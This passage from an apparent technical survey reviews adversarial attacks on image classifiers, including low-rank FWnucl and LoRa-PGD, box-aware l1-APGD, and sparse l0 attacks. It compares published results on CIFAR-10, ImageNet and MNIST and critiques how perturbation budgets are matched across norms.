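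rescaling $v$ to unit norm each time. Apart from the rescaling, the outer function $\psi_{p'}$ is the linear oracle of the $\ell_p$ ball. For $p=\infty$ it keeps only the signs, so every value with a non-zero input goes to the limit, whatever $q$ is. The choice of $q$ can still change the arrangement of the signs. At $q=1$ the update gives every responding hidden unit equal weight, and at larger $q$ it gives more weight to the units that respond most strongly.

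When Khrulkov and Oseledets kept $p=\infty$ and raised $q$ from 1 to 5 for one layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, the perturbation developed clearer edge-like patterns. This change would not affect the ratio of $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ norm, which is at its maximum for any pattern in which all values are at the limit. The fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, also rose and peaked near $q=5$.

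The perturbations also varied with the layer and network used to build them. With $q=10$ and a radius of 10/255, a perturbation built from 64 images and the second pooling layer of VGG-19 fooled that network on 60 per cent of 50,000 ImageNet images. One built from the next layer looked different and fooled it on 33 per cent.

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, added an $\ell_0$ limit to the distortion set. At each update, their method finds the largest entries of $J^{\top}\psi_q(Jv)$, sets the perturbation there to the maximum allowed magnitude with matching signs, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The resulting perturbations are dots or small squares scattered over the image, covering 5 per cent of the pixels.

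These sparse perturbations fooled ResNet-101 on 94.6 per cent of images, compared with 50.1 per cent for the dense version. However, Kuvshinova and colleagues used very unequal budgets, letting each dot change by the full pixel range but limiting the dense perturbation to 10/255. On a 224-by-224 image, the sparse perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of at least 50 before clipping, and the dense one about 15.

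They also looked for the number of dots at which the two versions had about the same fooling rate. For ResNet-101, that number was roughly 186, or 0.37 per cent of the pixels. The $\ell_2$ norm of such a perturbation is between 14 and 24, depending on how many of each pixel's three colour values change. Perturbations from two sets can therefore be about equally effective and have broadly similar $\ell_2$ norms, even though one changes almost every pixel and the other changes fewer than one in 200.

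The earlier trend with $q$ did not hold in these experiments. The best sparse perturbation used $q=1$ for all nine networks in the main comparison, and low values also worked better in the dense version for most networks. The dots in VGG-19's sparse perturbations were more evenly spaced at $q=1$ than at higher values. The arrangement also varied between networks under the same $\ell_0$ limit. For a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches before processing it, the dots formed a nearly regular grid along the patch boundaries. For the EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, they looked more like white noise.

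## Attack experiments with low-rank perturbations

In theory, an attack confined to a nuclear-norm ball should build its perturbation from a few strong patterns. Kazemi and colleagues tested how well such perturbations fool classifiers, using an attack they call FWnucl. They measured accuracy under attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in a 2020 preprint, did the same for ImageNet in a 2021 version, and added newer defences and more comparisons with other attacks in the 2022 journal paper. FWnucl often lowers accuracy further than standard attacks do. How much of this advantage is due to the nuclear-norm ball depends on the solver, the defence and the norm used to compare budgets.

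### How FWnucl works

FWnucl applies the Frank-Wolfe method to the max-loss problem, so each step moves the perturbation part of the way towards the oracle's rank-one answer. The step length is

$$\gamma_t = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\langle \nabla \ell(x_t),\, s_t - x_t\rangle}{L\,\|s_t - x_t\|_2^2}\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the oracle's answer and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The numerator is the Frank-Wolfe gap. If the limit $L$ holds, this step length gives the largest rise in the loss that the attacker can be sure of.

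$L$ is unknown for a deep network, so it is effectively a hyperparameter, and Kazemi and colleagues say it is the only one. For a single channel, the gap at the original image is $r\sigma_1$ and the distance to the oracle's output is $r$, so the first step size is $\gamma_0 = \min(1, \sigma_1/(Lr))$. When $\sigma_1$ is below $Lr$, the perturbation after this step has nuclear norm $\sigma_1/L$, whatever the radius. A large $L$ or a weak gradient can therefore leave much of the budget unused.

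On MNIST, successful attacks on a LeNet, a small convolutional network, had a mean nuclear norm of 1.26, although the limit was 1. The final clamping to valid pixel values probably caused the excess, because most of the background is black and can't get any darker.

For colour images, the radius may limit each channel separately. On one CIFAR-10 model, FWnucl at radius 1 produced perturbations with a mean nuclear norm of 1.00 and a mean $\ell_2$ norm of 1.49. No single matrix can have these norms, because the nuclear norm of a matrix is never smaller than its $\ell_2$ norm. The figures are possible if the table averages the nuclear norm over channels, since three channels with nuclear norm 1 can have a joint $\ell_2$ norm of up to $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, which they reach when each has rank one. Radius 1 would then allow a total nuclear norm of 3.

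### Two solvers in the same ball

In the appendix to their 2020 preprint, Kazemi and colleagues compared FWnucl with PGD in the same nuclear-norm balls. Both solvers took 20 steps against networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They also repeated FWnucl at radii 1 and 3 from random starting points. The table gives the accuracy after each attack, in per cent.

| Network and radius | FWnucl | FWnucl, random start | PGD in the nuclear ball |
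|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, radius 1 | 44.28 | 34.64 | 78.38 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, radius 3 | 3.06 | 0.45 | 74.46 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, radius 5 | 0.19 | – | 58.57 |
| LeNet on MNIST, radius 1 | 95.26 | 95.00 | 95.36 |
| LeNet on MNIST, radius 3 | 92.76 | 85.37 | 87.48 |
| LeNet on MNIST, radius 5 | 90.39 | – | 69.50 |

At radius 1 on CIFAR-10, PGD barely reduced the network's accuracy from its clean value of 81.25 per cent, while FWnucl nearly halved it. On MNIST, PGD was the stronger solver at the larger radii. At radius 5, it reduced the LeNet's accuracy to 69.50 per cent, compared with 86.61 per cent for FWnucl after 100 steps.

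These gaps are as large as many of the gaps between attacks in different distortion sets. Running only FWnucl on MNIST, or only PGD on CIFAR-10, would have made the network look more robust in the nuclear norm than it is. A random start improves the attack, but the perturbation is then no longer guaranteed to have low rank.

### A defence that relies on low rank

FWnucl was motivated partly by ME-Net, a defence that deletes some of an image's pixels at random and fills them in again by matrix completion, which favours low-rank images. Photographs are close to low rank and noise is not, so the procedure should remove ordinary adversarial noise, but a low-rank perturbation might survive it.

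The results give little support to the idea that ME-Net is especially vulnerable to low-rank perturbations. On CIFAR-10, FWnucl at radius 3 left the ME-Net version of ResNet-18 with 4.01 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.99 per cent for $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255. PGD was stronger on the other two networks, leaving 12.73 per cent accuracy on a wide ResNet and 9.14 per cent on ResNet-50, compared with FWnucl's 16.04 and 17.81 per cent. If ME-Net had this special weakness, FWnucl's advantage over PGD should have been larger with ME-Net than with ordinary adversarial training. Yet after ordinary adversarial training, the same FWnucl attack left all three networks with about 3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 to 53 per cent for PGD.

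### FWnucl and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10

The journal paper tests more recent defences, including AT-AWP, which combines adversarial training with adversarial perturbations of the network's weights. AT-AWP's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 85.57 per cent. FWnucl reduced this to 36.46 per cent at radius 1 and 1.68 per cent at radius 3, while AutoAttack in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 reduced it to 53.90 per cent.

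AutoAttack's perturbations appear much smaller, with a mean $\ell_2$ norm of 0.54 against 1.49 for FWnucl at radius 1. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to the way AutoAttack spends its pixel budget, but the averaging is a better explanation. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. The mean of 0.54 fits if the average includes images that AutoAttack left unchanged, either because the network already misclassified them or because the attack failed. Dividing each mean by the share of images successfully attacked gives plausible values at all four radii:

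| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Reported mean $\ell_2$ | Images successfully attacked (%) | Implied mean $\ell_2$ for these images | Largest possible $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 13.45 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 0.54 | 31.67 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| 16/255 | 2.32 | 69.28 | 3.35 | 3.48 |
| 32/255 | 5.49 | 85.25 | 6.44 | 6.96 |

FWnucl's averages seem to exclude unchanged images, since its mean nuclear norm equals the full radius. On the images each attack changed, FWnucl at radius 1 therefore used slightly less $\ell_2$ distortion on average than AutoAttack at 8/255.

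The same correction applies to the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. AutoAttack's reported mean of 0.982 at 8/255 falls to about 0.94 when only the images it changed are counted, below FWnucl's 0.973 at radius 1. So the published averages understate how well FWnucl compares with AutoAttack on this model.

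But the model had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which puts an $\ell_\infty$ attack at a disadvantage. On a ResNet-18 trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations, the order reversed, with AutoAttack at 8/255 leaving 24.2 per cent accuracy and FWnucl at radius 1 leaving 32.6 per cent. Their $\ell_2$ norms were nearly equal, at 1.68 and 1.64 respectively. The dataset also matters. On CIFAR-100, FWnucl at radius 1 left an AT-AWP model with 42.67 per cent accuracy and AutoAttack at 8/255 left 28.84 per cent.

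### An $\ell_2$ attack as the baseline

An attacker under an $\ell_\infty$ limit gains nothing by keeping the $\ell_2$ norm small, so low $\ell_2$ distortion is more meaningful if FWnucl can match an attack designed to minimise it. The journal paper contains such a comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-18, with norms averaged over successful attacks only.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Mean $\ell_2$ | Mean nuclear norm | Mean $\ell_\infty$ | Pixels changed, of 1,024 |
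|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1 | 32.6 | 1.64 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 1,022 |
| AutoAttack $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 65.7 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1,022 |
| AutoAttack $\ell_2$, radius 1 | 33.7 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 0.12 | 1,022 |
| AutoAttack $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 24.2 | 1.68 | 4.10 | 0.031 | 1,022 |

FWnucl and the $\ell_2$ attack at radius 1 are about equally effective, but FWnucl uses 64 per cent more $\ell_2$ distortion and the $\ell_2$ attack uses about twice the nuclear norm. At an equal nuclear norm of about 1, FWnucl reduces accuracy to 32.6 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent for the $\ell_2$ attack. At roughly equal $\ell_2$ norm, the $\ell_2$ attack is much stronger. A separate table for the same kind of network reports 9.57 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5. Each attack is stronger when the two are compared at equal size in the norm it was designed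 for, which matches the theoretical result for the single best steps.

The norms also reveal how concentrated the perturbations were. If a channel consists of $k$ equally strong patterns, its nuclear norm is $\sqrt{k}$ times its $\ell_2$ norm. Treating the three channels alike, we can estimate

$$k \approx \frac{3\,\|\delta\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2},$$

with the nuclear norm averaged over channels as in the table. This gives about 1.1 patterns for FWnucl, 13 for the $\ell_2$ attack at radius 1 and 18 for the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Random noise on a 32-by-32 channel would give about 23. FWnucl's perturbations were therefore close to rank one even after 20 steps, and those of the standard attacks were much less concentrated.

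### Results on ImageNet

The contrast in distortion is more striking on larger images. Kazemi and colleagues attacked an $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 66.66 per cent:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Mean $\ell_2$ | Mean nuclear norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1 | 51.58 | 1.45 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FWnucl, radius 3 | 24.90 | 3.62 | 2.91 | 0.99 |
| FWnucl, radius 5 | 11.01 | 5.31 | 4.86 | 0.98 |
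| AutoAttack $\ell_\infty$, radius 4/255 | 46.23 | 5.94 | 31.05 | 0.96 |
| AutoAttack $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 25.19 | 11.76 | 60.95 | 0.89 |

At radius 3, FWnucl was as effective as AutoAttack at 8/255, and its perturbations had less than a third of the $\ell_2$ norm. According to the journal text, accuracy under FWnucl is 23 per cent lower in this comparison, but the table gives 24.90 against 25.19, a difference of 0.29 percentage points.

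AutoAttack's $\ell_2$ norm again follows almost entirely from the radius. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 12.17. The abstract's claim that FWnucl needs only half the $\ell_2$ distortion of "white-box attacks like PGD" is based on the same kind of comparison.

Another table gives an $\ell_2$ baseline for ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. At nominal radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, accuracy was 60.91, 54.24 and 57.90 per cent under FWnucl, and 58.89, 53.74 and 49.33 per cent under AutoAttack in $\ell_2$ balls. The table doesn't list the $\ell_2$ norms of FWnucl's perturbations. If they were close to the 1.45 measured at radius 1 on the other ResNet-50, the fair comparison for FWnucl at radius 1 is AutoAttack at radius 1.5, which left accuracy about five points lower.

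The classifier's accuracy under FWnucl in that series should not rise between radius 1 and radius 1.5, because the larger ball contains every perturbation that succeeded at radius 1. Either the attack searched the larger ball badly or one of the numbers is a misprint. In the first case, the true accuracy at radius 1.5 is at most 54.24 per cent.

### Does a nuclear-norm limit cause blur?

Kazemi and colleagues describe the visible effect of FWnucl as blurring and contrast its gradual variation with PGD's abrupt changes. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, including a CIFAR-10 image attacked at radii up to 30, although radius 3 was enough to change its class. They did not measure sharpness or the perturbations' frequency content.

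Blurring an image replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which removes fine detail. FWnucl instead adds a few patterns to the image. A nuclear-norm limit does not favour smooth patterns, because shuffling the rows or columns of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. For example, a checkerboard alternates at every pixel but has rank one, just as a uniform patch does. If FWnucl's perturbations look smooth, the smoothness must come from the leading singular vectors of the gradient, which depend on the network and the image.

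The layout also depends on the network, and the journal paper's pictures show visibly different patterns for three networks on the same ImageNet image. Perturbations made for one of these networks fooled the other two on only 12 to 18 per cent of images. On CIFAR-10, transfer was between 84 and 91 per cent, but at radius 5, well above the radius of 1 at which Kazemi and colleagues judged the perturbations invisible.

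### Does FWnucl target the object?

Kazemi and colleagues also claim that FWnucl changes the parts of the image that matter for its class. They compared perturbations with class activation maps, heat maps that show which regions contribute most to a class's score. In their ImageNet examples, FWnucl's changes fell mostly on the highlighted regions, such as an animal's head and body, while PGD and FGSM also changed the background.

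The comparison can't show that the nuclear norm is responsible for the concentration on the object, because PGD and FGSM used an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which favours equal changes everywhere. An $\ell_2$ attack might concentrate on the object too. A rank-one pattern also follows an outline poorly, because it is the product of one vertical and one horizontal profile. At best it covers a rectangular area around the object.

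Kazemi and colleagues add that PGD changed about 11 times as many pixels as FWnucl at radius 1 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, FWnucl changed 1,022 of 1,024 pixels, and according to the 2020 preprint, rank-one steps generally involve many pixels. Rounding could account for much of the discrepancy. A rank-one perturbation of nuclear norm 1 changes the pixels of a 224-by-224 channel by a root mean square of 1/224, or 1.1 brightness levels out of 255. Many of the changes would be less than half a level and would disappear in an 8-bit image. On a CIFAR-10 channel, the root mean square is 8 levels, so few changes would disappear.

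The journal paper's only numerical measure of targeting is the share of a perturbation that falls on influential pixels. The paper ranks pixels by how much changing them would help the attack and, in its tables, counts those above the 30th percentile as influential, which includes most pixels. On the $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-18, FWnucl scored 0.998, the same as AutoAttack under both an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so by this measure it was no better targeted than the standard attacks.

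### Confining the perturbation to groups of pixels

The grouped version, FWnucl-group, adds a rank-one pattern to one block of pixels at each step. On ImageNet, Kazemi and colleagues weighted the blocks by local variance, and the example perturbations are confined to patches around the object.

On CIFAR-10, grouping changed far fewer pixels but weakened the attack. At radius 1, FWnucl-group changed 148 pixels on average and left the $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-18 with 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 32.6 per cent for plain FWnucl. It needed radius 3 to lower accuracy to 34.6 per cent, with 225 changed pixels and an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.02. Equal radii are again a poor basis for comparison, because the grouped perturbations at radius 1 had little more than half the nuclear norm of the plain ones. The published rule for choosing a block is also suboptimal for this norm, so the results may understate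 how effective attacks within this set can be.

The journal paper claims that FWnucl-group outperforms other sparse attacks, including StrAttack, which also changes groups of pixels, and Coordinate Search, which looks for a small number of individual pixels. The CIFAR-10 comparison is unusable because the table lists mean $\ell_\infty$ norms above 2 for both of these attacks. This is impossible for images with values between 0 and 1, so their perturbations were probably on a different scale.

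The MNIST figures for Coordinate Search are plausible, and they contradict the claim at radius 1. Coordinate Search changed 32 pixels and left a LeNet with 90.7 per cent accuracy, while FWnucl-group changed 55 pixels and left it with 97 per cent. At radius 3, FWnucl-group reduced accuracy further, to 77 per cent, but changed 71 pixels.

Later researchers have also been critical. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) list FWnucl among earlier group attacks that, in their experience, either succeed too rarely or do not always produce structured perturbations. In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025) say that norms over groups of pixels are hard to optimise when the objective is not convex.

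### Training on nuclear perturbations

Kazemi and colleagues also used FWnucl for adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each trained with a different attack.

| Attack used in training | Clean images (%) | FWnucl, radius 1.5 (%) | AutoAttack $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 (%) | AutoAttack $\ell_\infty$, radius 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1.5 | 79.59 | 28.22 | 54.57 | 50.10 |
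| PGD $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 89.97 | 11.54 | 66.63 | 61.34 |
| PGD $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 81.25 | 19.14 | 58.38 | 65.12 |

Each network did best against the kind of attack it had trained on. Training on FWnucl lowered accuracy in all three other columns. On MNIST, training on the matching attack did not work best. A LeNet trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 86.04 per cent accuracy against FWnucl at radius 3, compared with 77.50 per cent for one trained on FWnucl at that radius.

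### Limiting the rank directly

LoRa-PGD, an attack by Savostianova and colleagues, writes each colour channel of the perturbation as a product $UV$, where $U$ has $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows, so the rank is at most $r$ throughout the search. Each iteration takes normalised gradient steps in $U$ and $V$, rescales the product to the full budget and clamps the image to the valid range. Unlike a nuclear-norm ball, the set of matrices with rank at most $r$ is not convex, since the average of two rank-one matrices can have rank two. The exposed-face condition therefore does not apply to this attack.

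They tested LoRa-PGD with 10 steps on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using one undefended network and four adversarially trained ones per dataset. PGD had an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. LoRa-PGD's perturbations had the same $\ell_2$ norm as PGD's in one experiment and the same nuclear norm in the other. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in per cent, for four of the eight defended models, listed by their RobustBench names. Ranks are percentages of the maximum, so 10 per cent means rank 3 on CIFAR-10. The equal-$\ell_2$ results are from a random start.

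| Model | PGD | Equal $\ell_2$, rank 10% | Equal $\ell_2$, rank 50% | Equal nuclear norm, rank 10% | Equal nuclear norm, rank 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2023, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Rice2020, CIFAR-10 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 65.1 |
| Wong2020, ImageNet | 30.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Salman2020, ImageNet | 39.9 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 29.6 |

At equal $\ell_2$ norm, PGD was stronger than LoRa-PGD on all eight defended models at every rank. The gap was often small, and with the best rank and starting point LoRa-PGD came within 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points of PGD. At equal nuclear norm, LoRa-PGD was stronger on every model. Raising the rank helped LoRa-PGD at equal $\ell_2$ norm, while lowering it helped at equal nuclear norm.

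On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, LoRa-PGD in its best setting reduced accuracy to 0.9 per cent, while PGD at equal $\ell_2$ length reduced it to 1.8 per cent. PGD should have done better, because its ball also contains every low-rank perturbation of that length. Its ten steps evidently missed some successful perturbations.

The low-rank search may contribute little, since Savostianova and colleagues found essentially the same accuracy when they ran ordinary PGD and truncated its final perturbation to the chosen rank. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, LoRa-PGD took 287 milliseconds per batch, compared with 378 for this two-stage method and 275 for plain PGD. Its practical benefit is that it uses less memory, because storing the two factors of an $N$-by-$N$ channel takes $2rN$ numbers instead of $N^2$. This cuts memory on CIFAR-10 by about four fifths at rank 3, but saves nothing at half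 the maximum rank.

### How to match budgets between norms

Matching the nuclear norm gives a low-rank attack a larger $\ell_2$ budget. In the earlier comparison on an $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-18, the $\ell_2$ attack's perturbations had the same ratio of nuclear to $\ell_2$ norm as 13 equally strong patterns per channel. A rank-3 perturbation with the same nuclear norm would have an $\ell_2$ norm at least $\sqrt{13/3}$, or about 2.1, times as large. If PGD's perturbations in the LoRa-PGD tests had a similar ratio, matching the nuclear norm raised LoRa-PGD's $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to more than 1.

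An increase of this size also strengthens ordinary attacks. When Kazemi and colleagues doubled the $\ell_2$ radius of PGD from 0.5 to 1, the accuracy of their ResNet-18 fell from 69.38 to 41.01 per cent. The Rice2020 model had a similar accuracy of 69.8 per cent under PGD at 0.5, and 50.8 per cent under rank-3 LoRa-PGD with a matched nuclear norm. The networks differ, but the extra $\ell_2$ budget could explain the whole improvement.

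An attacker limited in nuclear norm should use low-rank perturbations, while one limited in $\ell_2$ norm should not restrict the rank. But to compare how much harm different shapes of perturbation do, an experimenter must first fix their size in some norm, and the choice of norm can determine the result. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) matches energy in its experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to separate the size of a perturbation from its geometry. It compares four kinds of perturbation and tracks how each changes the rank of the image. It matches energy before clipping to the valid range, so the perturbations that reach the network can still differ in size.

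### Newer low-rank attacks

Liu and colleagues apply low-dimensional perturbations to black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs. They use gradients from a different model to learn a small subspace, then restrict the attack's random search directions to it. They report higher success with fewer queries. This suggests that a small subspace can guide a search, but the subspace need not contain images of low matrix rank, so the result provides little evidence about nuclear-norm balls.

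*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) provides a closer test of FWnucl, using video. It runs FWnucl and LoRa-PGD against Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, to look for one perturbation that would hide the objects in every frame of a clip from a fixed camera. The paper's own attack, AO-Exp, subtracts a penalty on the nuclear and $\ell_2$ norms from the loss instead of setting a fixed radius, and updates the singular values multiplicatively.

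On 15 clips of a road junction, three of the attacks ended with similar nuclear norms, between 36 and 39. The number of detected objects fell to 82 per cent of the original under FWnucl, 48 per cent under LoRa-PGD at a tenth of the maximum rank, and 19 per cent under AO-Exp. On another dataset, of people walking through a surveilled area, FWnucl did not reduce detections on average (104 per cent of the original), while AO-Exp reduced them to 6 per cent. FWnucl had only 30 iterations against 100 for the other two, and Jacob and colleagues tuned AO-Exp's penalties for each dataset. These differences may partly explain the ranking, but the attacks again had very different effects at about the same nuclear norm.

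The AO-Exp perturbations lay mainly in the background, whereas FWnucl's ImageNet perturbations were concentrated on the object. Both attacks limit the nuclear norm, so the norm alone can't determine where the changes go. The difference likely comes from the tasks, because a universal perturbation has to work on every frame, and the people and cars move while the background stays in place.

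## Attack experiments with sparse and grouped perturbations

A low-rank perturbation can change every pixel of an image. Attackers who want to leave most pixels unchanged can use an $\ell_1$ ball, a limit on the number of changed pixels, or a penalty on the number of changed blocks. In the one-step theory, the best $\ell_1$ step changes a single pixel, but that calculation leaves out the box constraint.

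### The $\ell_1$ ball inside the pixel box

The $\ell_1$ ball usually used on CIFAR-10 has radius 12. Each of its extreme points changes one pixel value by 12, but the valid range is only 1, so none of them is a valid image. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) therefore took the intersection of the ball and the box of valid images as the distortion set and worked out the best step within it. The attacker ranks the pixel values by gradient magnitude, changes the first as far as the box allows, and continues down the list until the total change reaches the radius, so at most one changed value stops short of its limit.

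The four-pixel image and gradient from the earlier examples show the effect:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.7 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 8 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower left pixel has the largest gradient, but it can brighten by only 0.3. With a radius of 1, the attacker changes that pixel by 0.3 and the upper left pixel by the remaining 0.7, for a gain of $2.4 + 4.2 = 6.6$. An attacker who ignored the box would change only the lower left pixel, by 1. Clamping would then cut the change to 0.3 and the gain to 2.4.

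For an image with independent, uniformly random pixel values, Croce and Hein prove that the best step $\delta^{\star}$ of radius $r$ changes, on average, at least

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^{\star}\|_0 \ \ge\ \frac{\lfloor 3r \rfloor + 1}{2}$$

values, provided that $r$ is at most $(n-1)/2$. At radius 12 the bound is 18.5, and the exact average is about 24.7. This is close to what one would guess, since a random pixel value has room to move by 0.5 on average, and 24 such moves use up a budget of 12.

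### Exact and two-stage projection

The box also changes the projection in PGD. Suppose that a gradient step has produced the perturbation $u$, and let $c_i$ be the distance that pixel $i$ can move in the direction of $u_i$ before it reaches black or white. The exact projection keeps the signs of $u$ and sets the magnitudes to

$$|\delta_i| = \max\big(0,\ \min(|u_i| - \lambda,\ c_i)\big),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the smallest number that brings the total within the budget. Computing it takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, the same as sorting the pixels. Earlier attacks projected onto the $\ell_1$ ball first and clamped to the box afterwards.

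In the example, a gradient step of size 0.1 gives $u = (0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.8,\ -0.3)$. Projecting onto the ball of radius 1 subtracts 0.275 from each magnitude and gives $(0.325,\ 0.125,\ 0.525,\ -0.025)$. Clamping then reduces the third entry to 0.3, so the attack uses only 0.775 of its budget. The exact projection subtracts 0.2 from each magnitude before clamping and gives $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ -0.1)$, which uses the whole budget. This raises the predicted gain from 4.9 to 5.9.

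Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage result is never further from the original image in $\ell_1$ distance than the exact projection, and under mild conditions is strictly closer. Two-stage projection therefore keeps pulling the attack into the interior of the set, which makes parts of the boundary hard to reach. In their simulations, the effect was strongest when each step changed fewer than about 50 values. SLIDE, an earlier $\ell_1$ version of PGD, changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10.

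### How $\ell_1$-APGD compares with earlier attacks

Croce and Hein combined the exact projection with a variable step in an attack called $\ell_1$-APGD. Its first steps change a fifth of the pixel values, so that the search covers the set quickly. Later steps change fewer values, depending on how sparse the best perturbation so far is. The attack also runs the first 30 per cent of its iterations in a ball of three times the permitted radius and the next 30 per cent in one of twice the radius. It then projects the result onto the permitted set and continues from there.

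The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images after 100-iteration attacks at radius 12. The B&B attack follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

| Model | Clean images | SLIDE | B&B | $\ell_1$-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019, trained for $\ell_\infty$ | 90.3 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 |
| Rice2020, trained for $\ell_2$ | 89.1 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 27.1 |
| Trained on $\ell_1$-APGD | 87.1 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 61.3 |

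$\ell_1$-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on eleven of twelve models. The exception, a defence that makes gradients uninformative, kept 41.4 per cent accuracy under $\ell_1$-APGD but only 20.2 per cent under a black-box attack. The differences between attacks shrank with more iterations and restarts, and B&B matched $\ell_1$-APGD on the Rice2020 model, where both reduced accuracy to 24.2 per cent. Exact projection also improved the older PGD attacks in almost every test, so part of $\ell_1$-APGD's advantage comes from searching the correct set.

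The attack also made $\ell_1$ adversarial training workable. Earlier attempts with PGD had produced networks that resisted the training attack but failed against others. Croce and Hein suspect that standard $\ell_1$ PGD makes perturbations of nearly constant sparsity, so training never covers the rest of the distortion set.

### Searching a set that is not convex

An $\ell_1$ limit only encourages sparsity, but an $\ell_0$ limit guarantees it by letting the attacker change at most $k$ pixels, each by any amount the box allows. If the loss were linear, the attacker could easily solve this problem by multiplying each pixel's gradient magnitude by how far the box lets it move, then changing the $k$ pixels with the largest products. In the example with $k=1$, the best choice is the upper left pixel, with $6 \times 0.8 = 4.8$, rather than the lower left one, with $8 \times 0.3 = 2.4$.

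An attack on a real network has to change which pixels it perturbs as the gradient changes. This is difficult because the set of sparse perturbations is not convex. For example, the average of two perturbations that change different single pixels changes two pixels, so a gradual move from one choice of pixel to the other leaves the set of one-pixel perturbations. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways.

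The simplest way to limit a perturbation to $k$ pixels is thresholding. PGD$_0$ takes a gradient step, keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest changes and resets the others. A new pixel can enter only if its change in a single step exceeds the accumulated change of a pixel already selected, so the attack easily gets stuck. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) splits the perturbation into a magnitude for every pixel and a mask of zeros and ones that selects $k$ pixels. Each pixel also has a continuous score, which the attack updates using the gradient, and the mask selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. A pixel's score can therefore rise over many steps before the pixel enters the perturbation. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

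Smoothing replaces the count of changed values with a differentiable function. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001 .$$

σ-zero minimises a function in which a change of 0.3 to a pixel value counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Minimising this function alone left small changes in every pixel value, so σ-zero also resets all changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

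Greedy methods build the perturbation pixel by pixel. GreedyFool, for instance, first adds pixels with large gradients and then removes the unnecessary ones.

### Results for single pixels

Zhong and Liu tested attacks that could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Like Sparse-PGD, SAIF uses a mask and magnitudes, but it updates both with Frank-Wolfe steps. Random search is a black-box method. The last column counts an image as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly against both versions of Sparse-PGD and against random search. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

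| Network trained on | Clean images | PGD$_0$ | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, better version | Random search | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 84.6 | 21.4 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| $\ell_1$-APGD | 80.7 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Sparse-PGD | 89.8 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

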